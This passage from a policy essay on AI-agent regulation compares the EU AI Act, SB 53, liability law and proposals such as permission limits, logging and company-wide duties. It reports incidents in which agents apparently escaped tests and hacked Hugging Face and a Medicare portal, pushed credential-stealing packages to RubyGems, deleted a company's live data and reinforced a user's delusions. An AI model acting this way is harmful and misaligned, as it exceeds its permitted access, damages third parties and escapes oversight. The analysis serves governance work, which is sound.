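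This uncertainty arose in practice with the RubyGems incident in May. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, an online software library for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about exploiting security flaws.

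Soares says the Act required the missing report. Euractiv more cautiously notes that the law does not clearly state how severe an incident must be to require a report. It also mentions another incident that OpenAI did not report, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. These cases suggest that OpenAI interprets the duty narrowly, but they do not prove that it broke the law.

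By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), states that Anthropic's case involved unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent formal requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

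California's SB 53 would probably have required even less, because an agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company will often fit none of the law's four categories of reportable incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and that a third category applies only after a catastrophe has happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

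When an incident qualifies, the developer has to report only the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November 2026.

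### Whether regulators can check

Even a clear duty would work only if someone noticed when a company ignored it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act relies largely on information that developers provide before a model goes on the market. The Code requires monitoring and updates after that, but periodic reports can meet most of those duties. An accurate report in January may contain little information about what the model does in June, when thousands of companies have connected it to their own software.

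The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. But withdrawal works less well against a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and was now using a different one.

Staffing is another constraint. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units that also deal with matters such as robotics. METR, a private organisation that tests frontier models almost entirely for risks from agents, had 30 people working on that one subject. The people who led the drafting of the Code recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit alone.

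Pay makes it difficult for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that its senior technical staff earn $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AISI and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. AISI also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Act doesn't explain where the AI Office will get the computing power for its tests.

Agents make enforcement harder because several authorities may be involved. National regulators generally enforce the rules on high-risk systems, and the AI Office enforces those on models. If one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office takes over. If a small firm builds its agent on another company's model, each authority may be responsible for only part of the case.

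Proving the cause of an incident is also difficult. A developer has to report an incident only if there is a causal link to its model, but an agent's mistake may result from a combination of the model, a faulty tool and a careless instruction. Each company involved may hold part of the evidence and reasonably think another should report the incident.

### What narrow rules leave out

These frameworks leave some things out deliberately, including most smaller models. The Commission can designate a smaller model that matches frontier models. A less capable model has no such status, even if it can delete a company's records, and many of the agents that businesses use could run on such a model.

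These frameworks also mostly exclude harms short of catastrophe. A biased hiring tool can seriously harm thousands of applicants, but discrimination is not among the EU's four named risks. Gardhouse and colleagues note that discrimination may not count as a systemic risk if it comes from an older model or from how an employer uses the tool. The PocketOS deletion fell far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophe.

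Frontier frameworks also have limited influence over what deployers do. Under the Code, developers should consider foreseeable tools and software that others may connect to their models. A developer can test a model with access to a typical email account, but it can't know that a customer will also give the agent the password to the customer's only backup. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the makers of the tools agents use are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, and that the Act relies mainly on contracts to involve them.

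Interactions between agents are a related problem. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the Code recognises harms that arise when no single model's output is harmful by itself. However, it does not explain whether developers are responsible for these harms or what they should do about them.

These limits have a good practical defence. If all of the AI Office's 125 staff worked on supervision, it would have about 12 people for each of ten developers, but fewer than one person for every two models if it had to supervise 300 models. The real ratios are lower because many of those staff do other work. The Code's drafters therefore wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

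Regulators can also ask for more substantial work when rules are narrow. AISI and its partner took five months to build a test network that was hard enough, and requiring similar work from a firm that adapts a small model for dentists would make little sense. Frontier frameworks roughly match Wang and colleagues' view that catastrophic risks can justify rules on the technology itself.

This defence is stronger for testing and safeguards than for incident reports. A short report takes a large developer very little effort, and minor incidents may give the earliest warning. OpenAI's agents were active on RubyGems about two months before they broke into Hugging Face. But a wider duty to report would have helped only if OpenAI had been looking for such activity, and independent security researchers, not OpenAI, made the RubyGems activity public in September.

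## Which risks each set of rules covers

Premise 3 holds that no other rule requires anyone to prevent the harms that decision-centred rules miss. It is false for the insurer in Paris, which has to protect its backups, but one exception says little about how much remains uncovered. Seven cases test the premise more widely:

1. A bank refuses a loan because of a credit model's score.
2. A hiring agent contacts 40 people and skips several thousand.
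3. A coding agent deletes the live data of a company that has no sectoral regulator.
4. A frontier model breaks into an outside company during a test.
5. Many trading or shopping agents react to the same news in the same way.
6. A chatbot agrees with a user's delusions for months, and the user ends up in hospital.
7. Someone adapts an open-weight model (one whose learned parameters anybody can download) for hacking, and the model is too small to reach the EU's compute threshold.

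The table shows who has a duty in each case, whether the duty applies before harm occurs, and who must be told. It uses the strictest European or American rule of each kind and includes enacted duties that have not yet taken effect. It leaves out general law, such as negligence and data protection.

| Case | Decision-centred rules | Financial-sector rules | Frontier frameworks | Before harm? | Who must be told |
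|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Loan refusal | Lender and credit agency | Bank, under non-binding guidance | No duty | Yes | The applicant |
| 2. Hiring agent | Employer and provider, probably | No duty | No duty | Yes | People it rejects, but probably not people it skips |
| 3. Deleted data | No duty | No duty | No duty specific to deletion | No | Nobody |
| 4. Breach during a test | No duty | No duty | Developer, but disputed | Yes, if the rules apply | The AI Office, perhaps |
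| 5. Agents reacting alike | No duty | Brokers and exchanges, for trading only | No clear duty | For trading only | Usually nobody |
| 6. Chatbot | No duty | No duty | Developer of a large model, but disputed | Yes, if the rules apply | The AI Office, perhaps |
| 7. Adapted small model | No duty | The target, if it is a financial firm | No duty, unless the Commission designates the model | Only at the target | The target's supervisor, after a major incident |

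### The disputed cells

The loan refusal is the clearest case. American lenders must also give reasons for a refusal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whatever software they use. In May 2025 the federal consumer finance agency withdrew its guidance on how to do this for complex models (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*), but the duty remains.

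In the breach case, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The problem in the last column is different: under both the EU's rules and California's, the developer reports to a public authority but has no duty to tell the company its model broke into. For example, no frontier framework would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia.

The rules for the fifth case differ between trading and shopping. A broker must block orders above its limits, and exchanges in the US and the EU must be able to halt trading after a sharp price movement. No shop has an equivalent duty. Suppose a chain has 10,000 tins of infant formula and normally sells 2,000 a day. A rumour of a shortage spreads, and 5,000 customers' agents each order four tins before breakfast, as a careful parent might. The orders total 20,000 tins, so half of them fail, and parents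 who shop in person find empty shelves.

Competition law may not help either. In a March 2026 paper, the UK's digital regulators listed algorithmic collusion among the risks of agents, according to Reed Smith's *regulators turn their attention to agentic ai*. But the law on collusion generally requires some agreement or contact between competitors, and agents that respond to the same rumour have neither.

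The chatbot case is hard to classify. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code must assess, but the Code focuses mostly on attempts to influence large populations or powerful people, which does not seem to describe a lonely user whose chatbot agrees too readily. The developer could reasonably call this an individual tragedy. However, if a chatbot with 500 million users harms one in 10,000 of them this way, it harms 50,000 people, which looks like a risk that spreads at scale. Tests that score one answer at a time would probably miss this harm, since each reply may seem merely sympathetic.

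Two other rules may cover part of this case. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies to systems of any size, but it is unclear whether a system's tendency to agree with people counts as a manipulative technique. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A user who believes the neighbours are spies might never trigger that protocol. Still, SB 243 shows that lawmakers can regulate a type of product, as well as decisions or frontier models.

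In the seventh case, suppose training the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the EU threshold. The Commission could still designate it, but only if it matched the most advanced models. The person who adapts it could in principle become a provider, which under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 normally happens when the adaptation uses more than a third of the original compute, here 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Further training on examples of hacking might take 10²¹ operations, one two-thousandth of that amount. Criminal law forbids the hacking itself, but a duty to file documentation will not deter someone who already plans to break that law.

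### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes no rule applies, as with the shopping agents. The publisher of the small open-weight model is another example, because nobody requires it to find out what the model could do after cheap further training.

In other cases a rule applies to someone who cannot control the risk. A broker can cap its own orders but cannot see that 49 other firms are about to sell the same bond. A bank must defend itself against the adapted model but has no influence over who downloads it. An employer whose staff use Copilot to filter job applications may have to test a model it cannot inspect. Somebody does have a duty beforehand in these cases, so they are not strictly coverage gaps, but the duty may prevent very little.

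Third, a rule may apply only after harm, so that someone must report the incident or pay for it but nobody had to prevent it. For example, if a vendor's coding agent deletes a company's product designs, the company may be able to sue the vendor, but no AI rule in the table required either of them to keep a backup.

A legislature that confused these gaps could easily choose the wrong remedy. Brokers already have duties, and giving them more would not let any of them see the whole market. Stricter incident reporting would not help the company that lost its designs.

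Premise 3 therefore holds for some cases and fails for others. The table can't show what share of AI harms the rules leave uncovered, because the cases are not a random sample. Most of them test areas where the rules looked weak.

### Attempts to measure coverage

Darapaneni and colleagues tried to be more systematic by scoring six regimes on how far each reaches eight "layers" of an AI system, from the data it starts with to what happens after it acts. The regimes are the EU's AI Act, India's data protection law, China's rules, American federal and state law, and two voluntary standards, one from the US standards institute NIST and one from the international body ISO. A score of 0 means that no provision reaches the layer, 1 means that the regime reaches it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance, 2 means that a general duty covers it, and 3 means that a specific, enforceable duty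 is aimed at it.

| Layer | Average score, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Source data | 2.3 |
| Retrieval of information | 1.2 |
| Model | 2.3 |
| Output | 1.7 |
| Memory | 1.0 |
| Agent (planning and delegation) | 0.3 |
| Action | 0.8 |
| Feedback | 1.7 |

Darapaneni and colleagues stress the difference between the first four layers, which average 1.9, and the last four, which average 1.0. But the feedback layer scores as high as the output layer, and memory scores almost as high as retrieval, so the weakness is mainly in the agent and action layers. On the agent layer, every binding regime scored zero and only the two voluntary standards scored higher.

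Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system in an Indian clinic that has authority to order follow-up tests. The system reads a note saying that the patient declines further testing, but books the test anyway. They conclude that the system could satisfy every rule that applies to it, and that none of those rules would have prevented the booking or recorded why it happened.

The paper describes its scores as judgements and publishes the basis for each one so that readers can change it. The American score of 1 for action deserves changing. The paper claims that no regime requires anyone to authorise each action, yet it bases this score on trading controls, and Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to check every order before it reaches the market. On the paper's scale, that is a 3, at least for brokers. Changing the score to 3 would raise the average for the action layer from 0.8 to 1.2.

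The choice of regimes matters more, because the European column contains only the AI Act and so leaves out rules such as DORA that do not mention AI. The study is good evidence that AI laws contain little about agents, but weaker evidence that this is true of the law as a whole.

The same problem affects a much larger project. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) builds on work at MIT that classified more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents by 24 types of risk and 14 economic sectors. A document scores 1 if it does not mention a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, and 3 if it refers to the risk clearly and describes it in several sentences.

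This method can handle far more documents than lawyers could analyse one by one, and it can show which risks legislators do not discuss. But it measures how much is written about a risk, which is a poor guide to what anyone has to do. A voluntary standard with three paragraphs on runaway agents would score higher than a binding rule that limits them in one sentence. The project's archive also includes only documents that deal directly with AI, so general rules on backups, payments or computer security would be missing unless someone had adapted them for AI.

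The *2025 AI Agent Index* examines developers instead of laws. According to *Governance & Regulation*, an online survey of research on agents, Staufer and colleagues examined 30 leading agents already in use and found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations or effects on society. A developer may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so the index does not show that the agents are unsafe. It also covers well-known products, but an agent that deletes a company's data may be one that an employee built in a few hours. Still, customers comparing those 30 products would often have found no published test results, and regulators would have had to ask for them.

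### The argument that general law is enough

The strongest reply to premise 3 is that the table leaves out most of the law. People already have duties not to damage property, mislead customers or mishandle personal data, and using an AI agent does not exempt them.

British regulators have made this argument most directly. The UK has no frontier framework. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that the government's 2022 policy paper said "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and left regulation to existing regulators. Four of them, responsible for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications, cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026) explains how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act on behalf of individuals.

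The ICO, the data protection regulator, had already used its powers. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 8 October the ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AISI about recent tests and deployments of agents, some of which had reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. "The fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," said Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence about agents.

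Data protection law covers the third case better than anything in the table. If a car rental company's database contains customers' names and bookings, the GDPR requires the company to secure it and be able to restore it promptly after an incident. If the data disappears, the company must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These duties apply to firms in every sector, and the security and recovery duty applies before anything goes wrong. Premise 3 is therefore at least partly false for a company like PocketOS.

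That does not help the furniture retailer if its product designs disappear, because they are not personal data. The ICO's enquiries are also limited to personal data. The ICO can ask whether OpenAI's models obtained credentials belonging to identifiable people, but the theft of answers to a hacking test is largely outside its remit.

The regulators have been more cautious than the slogan "existing law applies" suggests. In March, according to Reed Smith, they agreed that most agents fall within existing UK frameworks. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that the same forum warned two weeks later that agents were outpacing oversight. These positions are compatible, because an agent that misleads a customer breaks consumer law even if the regulator lacks the staff to detect it. Wiggin, a law firm, quotes the forum's view that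 autonomy, opaque interactions between agents and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

In November the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms that launch personal agents (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open", which suggests that the law does not require firms to consult them before launch.

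Loosemore points out that these regulators are also limited because they mainly protect consumers. If an agent enters the wrong start date for an illness on a disability benefit claim, the user could complain to the company that sold the agent, but that would not bring back several months of missed payments. Loosemore knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. The government accepted in its 2021 AI strategy that relying on existing regulators could produce inconsistent rules and overlapping remits. A benefit claim that goes wrong might also not be covered by any of them.

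### What liability adds

Most of the general law that applies to agents works through liability: whoever caused the harm has to pay for it. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes four routes to liability in American law. A victim can show that somebody was careless (negligence) or that a product was defective. Some activities are so dangerous that those who engage in them have to pay for foreseeable harm even if they were careful. Employers are also liable for what employees do at work, and courts might extend this rule to AI agents.

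Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely fits traditional liability law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch wants targeted refinements and thinks special difficulties arise only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) describe a Stanford white paper with a compatible conclusion: a company should not escape responsibility merely because the machine acted by itself.

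This seems right but incomplete. A farmer whose bull gets out cannot blame the bull. But somebody has to be held responsible, and according to the interface policy brief, that may not always happen. It says existing law will probably apply to agents, but it can be difficult to hold developers, users or anyone else accountable for harm that none of them intended or reasonably foresaw.

The liability of model developers is especially contested. An article on Lawfare explains that they already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. They may have to pay if they are negligent and their systems injure someone or damage property. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) nevertheless finds essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*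 (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

These views differ less than they seem to. The duty of care exists, but it is strongest for injury and damaged property, and the incidents of 2026 mostly involved neither. It is unclear whether a court would treat Hugging Face's clean-up costs as property damage, and whether OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable. Litigating these questions could take years.

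Even the choice of liability rule is unsettled. Lior, interviewed in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, calls this uncertainty the biggest legal gap. Some scholars would apply product liability and others negligence, while Lior prefers strict liability, under which the victim need not prove carelessness. Suppose a vendor tested its coding agent 3,000 times without a mistake, and the agent then deleted a customer's database. The vendor might win under negligence but would lose under strict liability. Under product liability, the result would depend on whether the court thought a safer design was practical.

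Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a new EU directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI from December 2026. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so the chatbot's user might have a claim. But only individuals can sue under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, so a company that lost its database would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

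### Paying afterwards and preventing beforehand

How well liability prevents harm depends on what a company expects to pay. If an agent has a probability *p* of causing harm *H* in a year, the victim can trace and prove the cause with probability *q*, and the company has assets and insurance worth *A*, the expected payment is roughly:

*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

If a startup's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £50 million of damage, the expected harm is £500,000 a year. If the startup could pay at most £2 million and victims had a 50% chance of proving their case, its expected payment would be 0.01 × 0.5 × £2 million, or £10,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for £100,000 a year would therefore benefit society but lose the startup money. A rule requiring the safeguard would not depend on the startup's assets or on anyone's ability to trace the cause.

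Rules made in advance also have drawbacks. The regulator has to know which safeguard to require, and careful firms have to pay for it along with careless ones. Liability does not depend on listing the dangers beforehand, which is an advantage when a capability is unexpected, but a negligence claim still requires that somebody could have foreseen the harm.

Liability is probably enough when the victim knows what happened and can prove it, money can repair the damage, and the company that pays is solvent and able to reduce the risk. The deleted database often meets these conditions. The victim notices within minutes, the logs record which command deleted it, and the loss is usually modest enough for the vendor to pay. The main obstacle is the contract, which may limit the vendor's liability to, for example, a year's fees of £3,000. Two businesses can reasonably agree to that limit if the customer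 understands the risk and keeps its own backup, but the customer's own customers never agreed to it.

Liability also has to give the right party a reason to be careful. Another Lawfare article argues that developers are often the only ones able to find and fix defects, but that a doctor who knowingly relies on a tool with a known error rate should share the blame. In 2024 a judge applied similar reasoning to hiring, letting discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a vendor of screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. PYMNTS notes that the vendor, as well as the employer, could therefore face direct liability. That gives the vendor a reason to test for bias, but people whom a hiring agent skipped without notice would rarely know they had a claim.

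The breach during a test is a mixed case. OpenAI can afford to pay, and no contract limits what it owes a stranger. Hugging Face also knew that it had a claim, but Services Australia might never have known that it had one if OpenAI had kept quiet. *q* would then be close to zero, however much money the developer had.

Proof is even harder when many agents are involved. Srinivasan (2026) explains that a deployer may not know which other agents its agent called, and that most such systems keep no record of what passed between them. A court can divide blame between several wrongdoers, but it needs evidence of what each contributed. Better records would not help much in the shopping case, because they would show 5,000 people each buying four tins.

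Liability rules are least effective against the adapted open-weight model. The hacker will try to stay hidden and probably could not pay for the damage. The victim could sue the model's publisher, which would reply that it never built a hacking tool and that a criminal did the harm. Axios notes that open models make it harder to decide who should pay. The new EU directive also does not apply to open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity.

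## Proposals for closing the gaps

Premise 4 is that the law needs another trigger. Existing rules cover the loan refusal and probably the hiring agent, so a new trigger is worth adding only if it helps with the other five cases. Regulators and scholars have discussed five main options.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who has the duty | Where it would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add actions to decisions | An AI output leads to a decision or action with a serious effect | The deployer | Deleted data, if the listed effects include it |
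| Limit permissions | An agent can do something serious or irreversible | The deployer | Deleted data, and partly the breach during a test |
| Regulate the assembler | A firm supplies a general-purpose agent | The firm that combines the model and tools | Deleted data, and agents reacting alike if they share a supplier |
| Regulate the company | A developer spends more than a set amount on AI | The developer | The breach, perhaps the chatbot, and the adapted model if its publisher is large |
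| Identify, log and report | An agent acts on outside systems or causes an incident | The agent's operator | Learning about the breach and proving who deleted data |

### Adding actions to decisions

The simplest change would be to write "decision or action" wherever a law now says "decision". Colorado did this in one definition but not in another. The White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, has gone further, though only for the government's own use of AI. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on listed interests.

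OMB's definition of high-impact AI includes effects on access to housing, credit and jobs, as well as on health and safety, critical infrastructure and high-value property. It covers effects on organisations as well as individuals, and applies whether or not a human oversees the use. Suppose an agent that tidies files deleted the records of a federal office that pays housing benefits. Most decision-centred rules would not apply because the agent made no decision about a person, but the effect on people's access to benefits could make the use high-impact under OMB's definition. If it did, the office would have had to test the agent, assess its impact and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe before using it.

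OMB also requires agencies to plan for a new assessment after a significant modification, which can include a change in performance. That could cover an office agent that gets a stronger model but keeps the same purpose.

The approach has continued through a change of government. Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both M-25-21 and the Biden administration's earlier memo to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The website PolicyRisk listed M-25-21 as still in force in May 2026.

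OMB attaches most duties to a use of AI rather than to each step, so an agent that takes 2,000 steps a day needs one impact assessment, with periodic updates. This answers the possible objection that the rule would cover far too much because almost everything an agent does is an action. OMB also reserves human review and appeals for people affected by "AI-enabled decisions", so no appeal is required when an agent opens a file.

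The "principal basis" test is less helpful. When software advises an official, the test excludes minor influences. But when an agent acts alone, its output is the only basis for the action, so the test depends entirely on whether the effect is significant, which somebody has to predict beforehand. An official who approves a tool for tidying files may not think of it as affecting anyone's housing. This trigger would also do little about the breach during a test, because nobody planned to use the models against Hugging Face.

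A legislature would also need to change OMB's exemptions before applying the rule to companies. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that, like Knight Capital's, only follows rules written by people. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that agencies must now disclose these waivers publicly. A company that could waive its own safeguards would have a conflict of interest, so a regulator would probably have to grant the waivers.

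### Permissions and reversibility

A second option is to base duties on what an agent can do. Singapore has the most developed version, which its digital minister announced in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current text, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, not a law.

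IMDA separates the range of actions open to an agent from its freedom to choose among them. An agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, however freely it plans its work. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, and no more access than the person who authorises it has. A human should approve irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Where possible, companies should make a forbidden action technically impossible instead of telling the agent not to take it.

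The OCC's tiering for banks is similar, but a law based on IMDA's approach could also cover the furniture retailer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* likewise recommends starting compliance with an inventory of an agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such an inventory would have shown beforehand that the software-costs agent could cancel the backups.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can sort actions. Dayos, which sells automation software, uses an agent to handle its own staff's IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step:

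- The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample.
- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause, but an engineer must approve the fix.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Undoing an action may not undo its consequences. Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible. The reset itself can be undone, but an impostor who requested it may have read the employee's email before anyone noticed. Dayos partly deals with this by scoring severity separately, so it could treat a finance director's password differently from an intern's. A legal duty would need to make companies consider the worst plausible consequence as well as the usual one.

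Permissions are also less informative for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. IMDA notes that these agents can do anything a person can do with a computer and browser. A company can still restrict which accounts the agent can log in to, and the websites it visits can require confirmation. Desai (2026) argues that server-side control over which requests are carried out constrains agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. For example, a storage company's server could block the deletion of a customer's only backup until a person confirmed it.

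Such limits work only if the security enforcing them holds, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A duty to contain agents would still apply to a developer's own tests and might have made OpenAI respond to the early warnings. Permission rules would do little to protect the chatbot's user, because a chatbot can reinforce delusions without any special access.

### Duties for whoever assembles the agent

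A deployer may not understand the agent it bought, and the model's developer may not know how another firm built the agent. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, therefore consider a new category in EU law, the "GPAI agent" (general-purpose AI agent). A firm that combined a general-purpose model with tools, memory and other software into a widely usable agent would have duties similar to a model developer's.

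One example is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. Its model might be too small to fall under the EU's strictest duties, and the AI Act does not class installing updates as a high-risk use. A mistake could still disable a very large number of computers.

They also argue that dealing with a shared risk once, at its source, is more efficient. Suppose 10,000 small firms each spend 20 hours assessing the same agent, for a total of 200,000 hours. If the supplier spent 2,000 hours on a thorough assessment and each customer spent two hours checking its own set-up, the total would fall to 22,000 hours. Customers would still have to do some checking, because only they know details such as where their backups are.

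Hacker and Holweg nevertheless concluded in April 2026 that there was "no major urgency" for reform. They think most of the risk starts in the underlying model, whose developer already has duties, and that another layer of rules would burden the many small firms that build agents. They also expect other laws to cover part of the risk, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products and mostly applies from December 2027. A general-purpose agent distinct enough from its model to need its own category seemed to them more theoretical than real.

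That seems too cautious about coding agents. Firms already sell general coding agents built on another company's model. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data, for example, was a Cursor product running on Anthropic's model. Whether such an agent needs confirmation before deleting a database depends largely on the software around the model. The concern about duplication is more convincing when one company makes both the model and the agent.

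Hacker and Holweg do recommend some smaller changes. An employer that uses a general assistant to filter job applications can become the provider of a high-risk system without having the information to comply. Legislators considered requiring model developers to help such firms, but dropped that requirement in the final negotiations. Hacker and Holweg want it restored, which would at least allow the employer to comply. Reed and colleagues would go further and divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated user primarily responsible.

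A supplier may also see patterns that its customers cannot. If 5,000 agents from one supplier all order infant formula on the same morning, that supplier could notice the surge and limit the orders. If the agents came from ten competing suppliers, each supplier might see only 500 orders, each reasonable on its own.

### Regulating the whole company

None of these options clearly covers a model that a developer tests but never sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan would tie the duties to the developer instead. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent over $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to do so this year. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

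One paper argues that AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because a model's safety depends on the developer's continuing work. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does later, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

Some of the risks they describe don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or might use its own model to trade on financial markets. It might also have a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each model could look acceptable when tested alone, but the two could be dangerous together.

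A company-wide duty could cover the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to settle whether the model was on the market. It could also cover a small open-weight model published by a very large developer. Rules triggered by capability give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models, because finding one brings new duties. A company-wide duty based on spending avoids this problem, because running another safety test does not change whether the rule covers a company that already spends billions.

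The obvious weakness of entity-based regulation is that it doesn't cover small developers, including those that publish models for others to adapt. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that government expertise is scarce and should go where the largest risks are. They also don't want it to be the only kind of regulation.

They also deliberately leave open what the duties require, and a good trigger achieves little if the duties are weak. The American advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. A law that only made developers follow their own policies would leave that problem mostly unsolved. Legislators could attach outside audits or minimum standards to the same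 trigger, but they would first have to agree on the standards. The chatbot's user would benefit only if the standards covered harm that builds up over months.

### Identification, logs and incident reports

People usually control someone who acts on their behalf through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt (2026) doubts that these methods will work for AI agents when the agents act at great speed and scale and nobody can interpret their decisions. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make agents more visible.

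Under IMDA's guidance, each agent would have a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically, and a record would link it to a person or department and show on whose behalf it was acting. A duty to report incidents could also require telling the victims. After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June, this duty would have required OpenAI to promptly tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare. Neither the EU's frontier rules nor California's would have done so.

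Hacker and Holweg doubt that logging every step is practical, because of the storage and energy it would take. How much it would take depends on what a company logs. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each log entry is 5 kilobytes, the log grows by 10 megabytes a day, or about 3.7 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Recording all the text the model generates might take ten times as much storage. One company could still manage that, but a billion such agents would produce about 37 billion gigabytes a year. A law could require companies to log actions and make recording the generated text optional.

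The loss of privacy may be the greater drawback, because a full log could contain every email and medical record the agent read. A duty to keep logs would therefore need limits on what the logs contain and how long companies keep them.

Identification would do little about the adapted model, because criminals will not label their agents honestly, but it would help more with ordinary disputes. Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" that shows how much authority an agent has, in a form that other computers can read. In Breeden's example of the fridge, the agent could carry a limit of £80 per order. A supermarket's computer could then detect that a £300 cheese order exceeded the agent's authority, and the order would not bind the customer. Hacker and Holweg also suggest a legal list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or only with extra safeguards, such as selling a company's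 core assets or making commitments above €1 million.

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems are not ready for this. They work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or when an agent creates other agents to help it.

### Narrow tools or subjects of norms

Faroldi, at the University of Pavia, offers regulators two more radical options. They could confine agents to settings narrow enough for ordinary risk assessment, or govern general agents more like people than like products. Faroldi sees these as complementary, with the first suited to bounded agents and the second to general ones.

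Confinement is easier to enforce. A coding agent that works only on a copy of a company's software cannot delete the live version unless it can break out. But strict confinement would ban the general assistants that many people want, and would stop a company from giving one agent access to both its contracts and its accounts.

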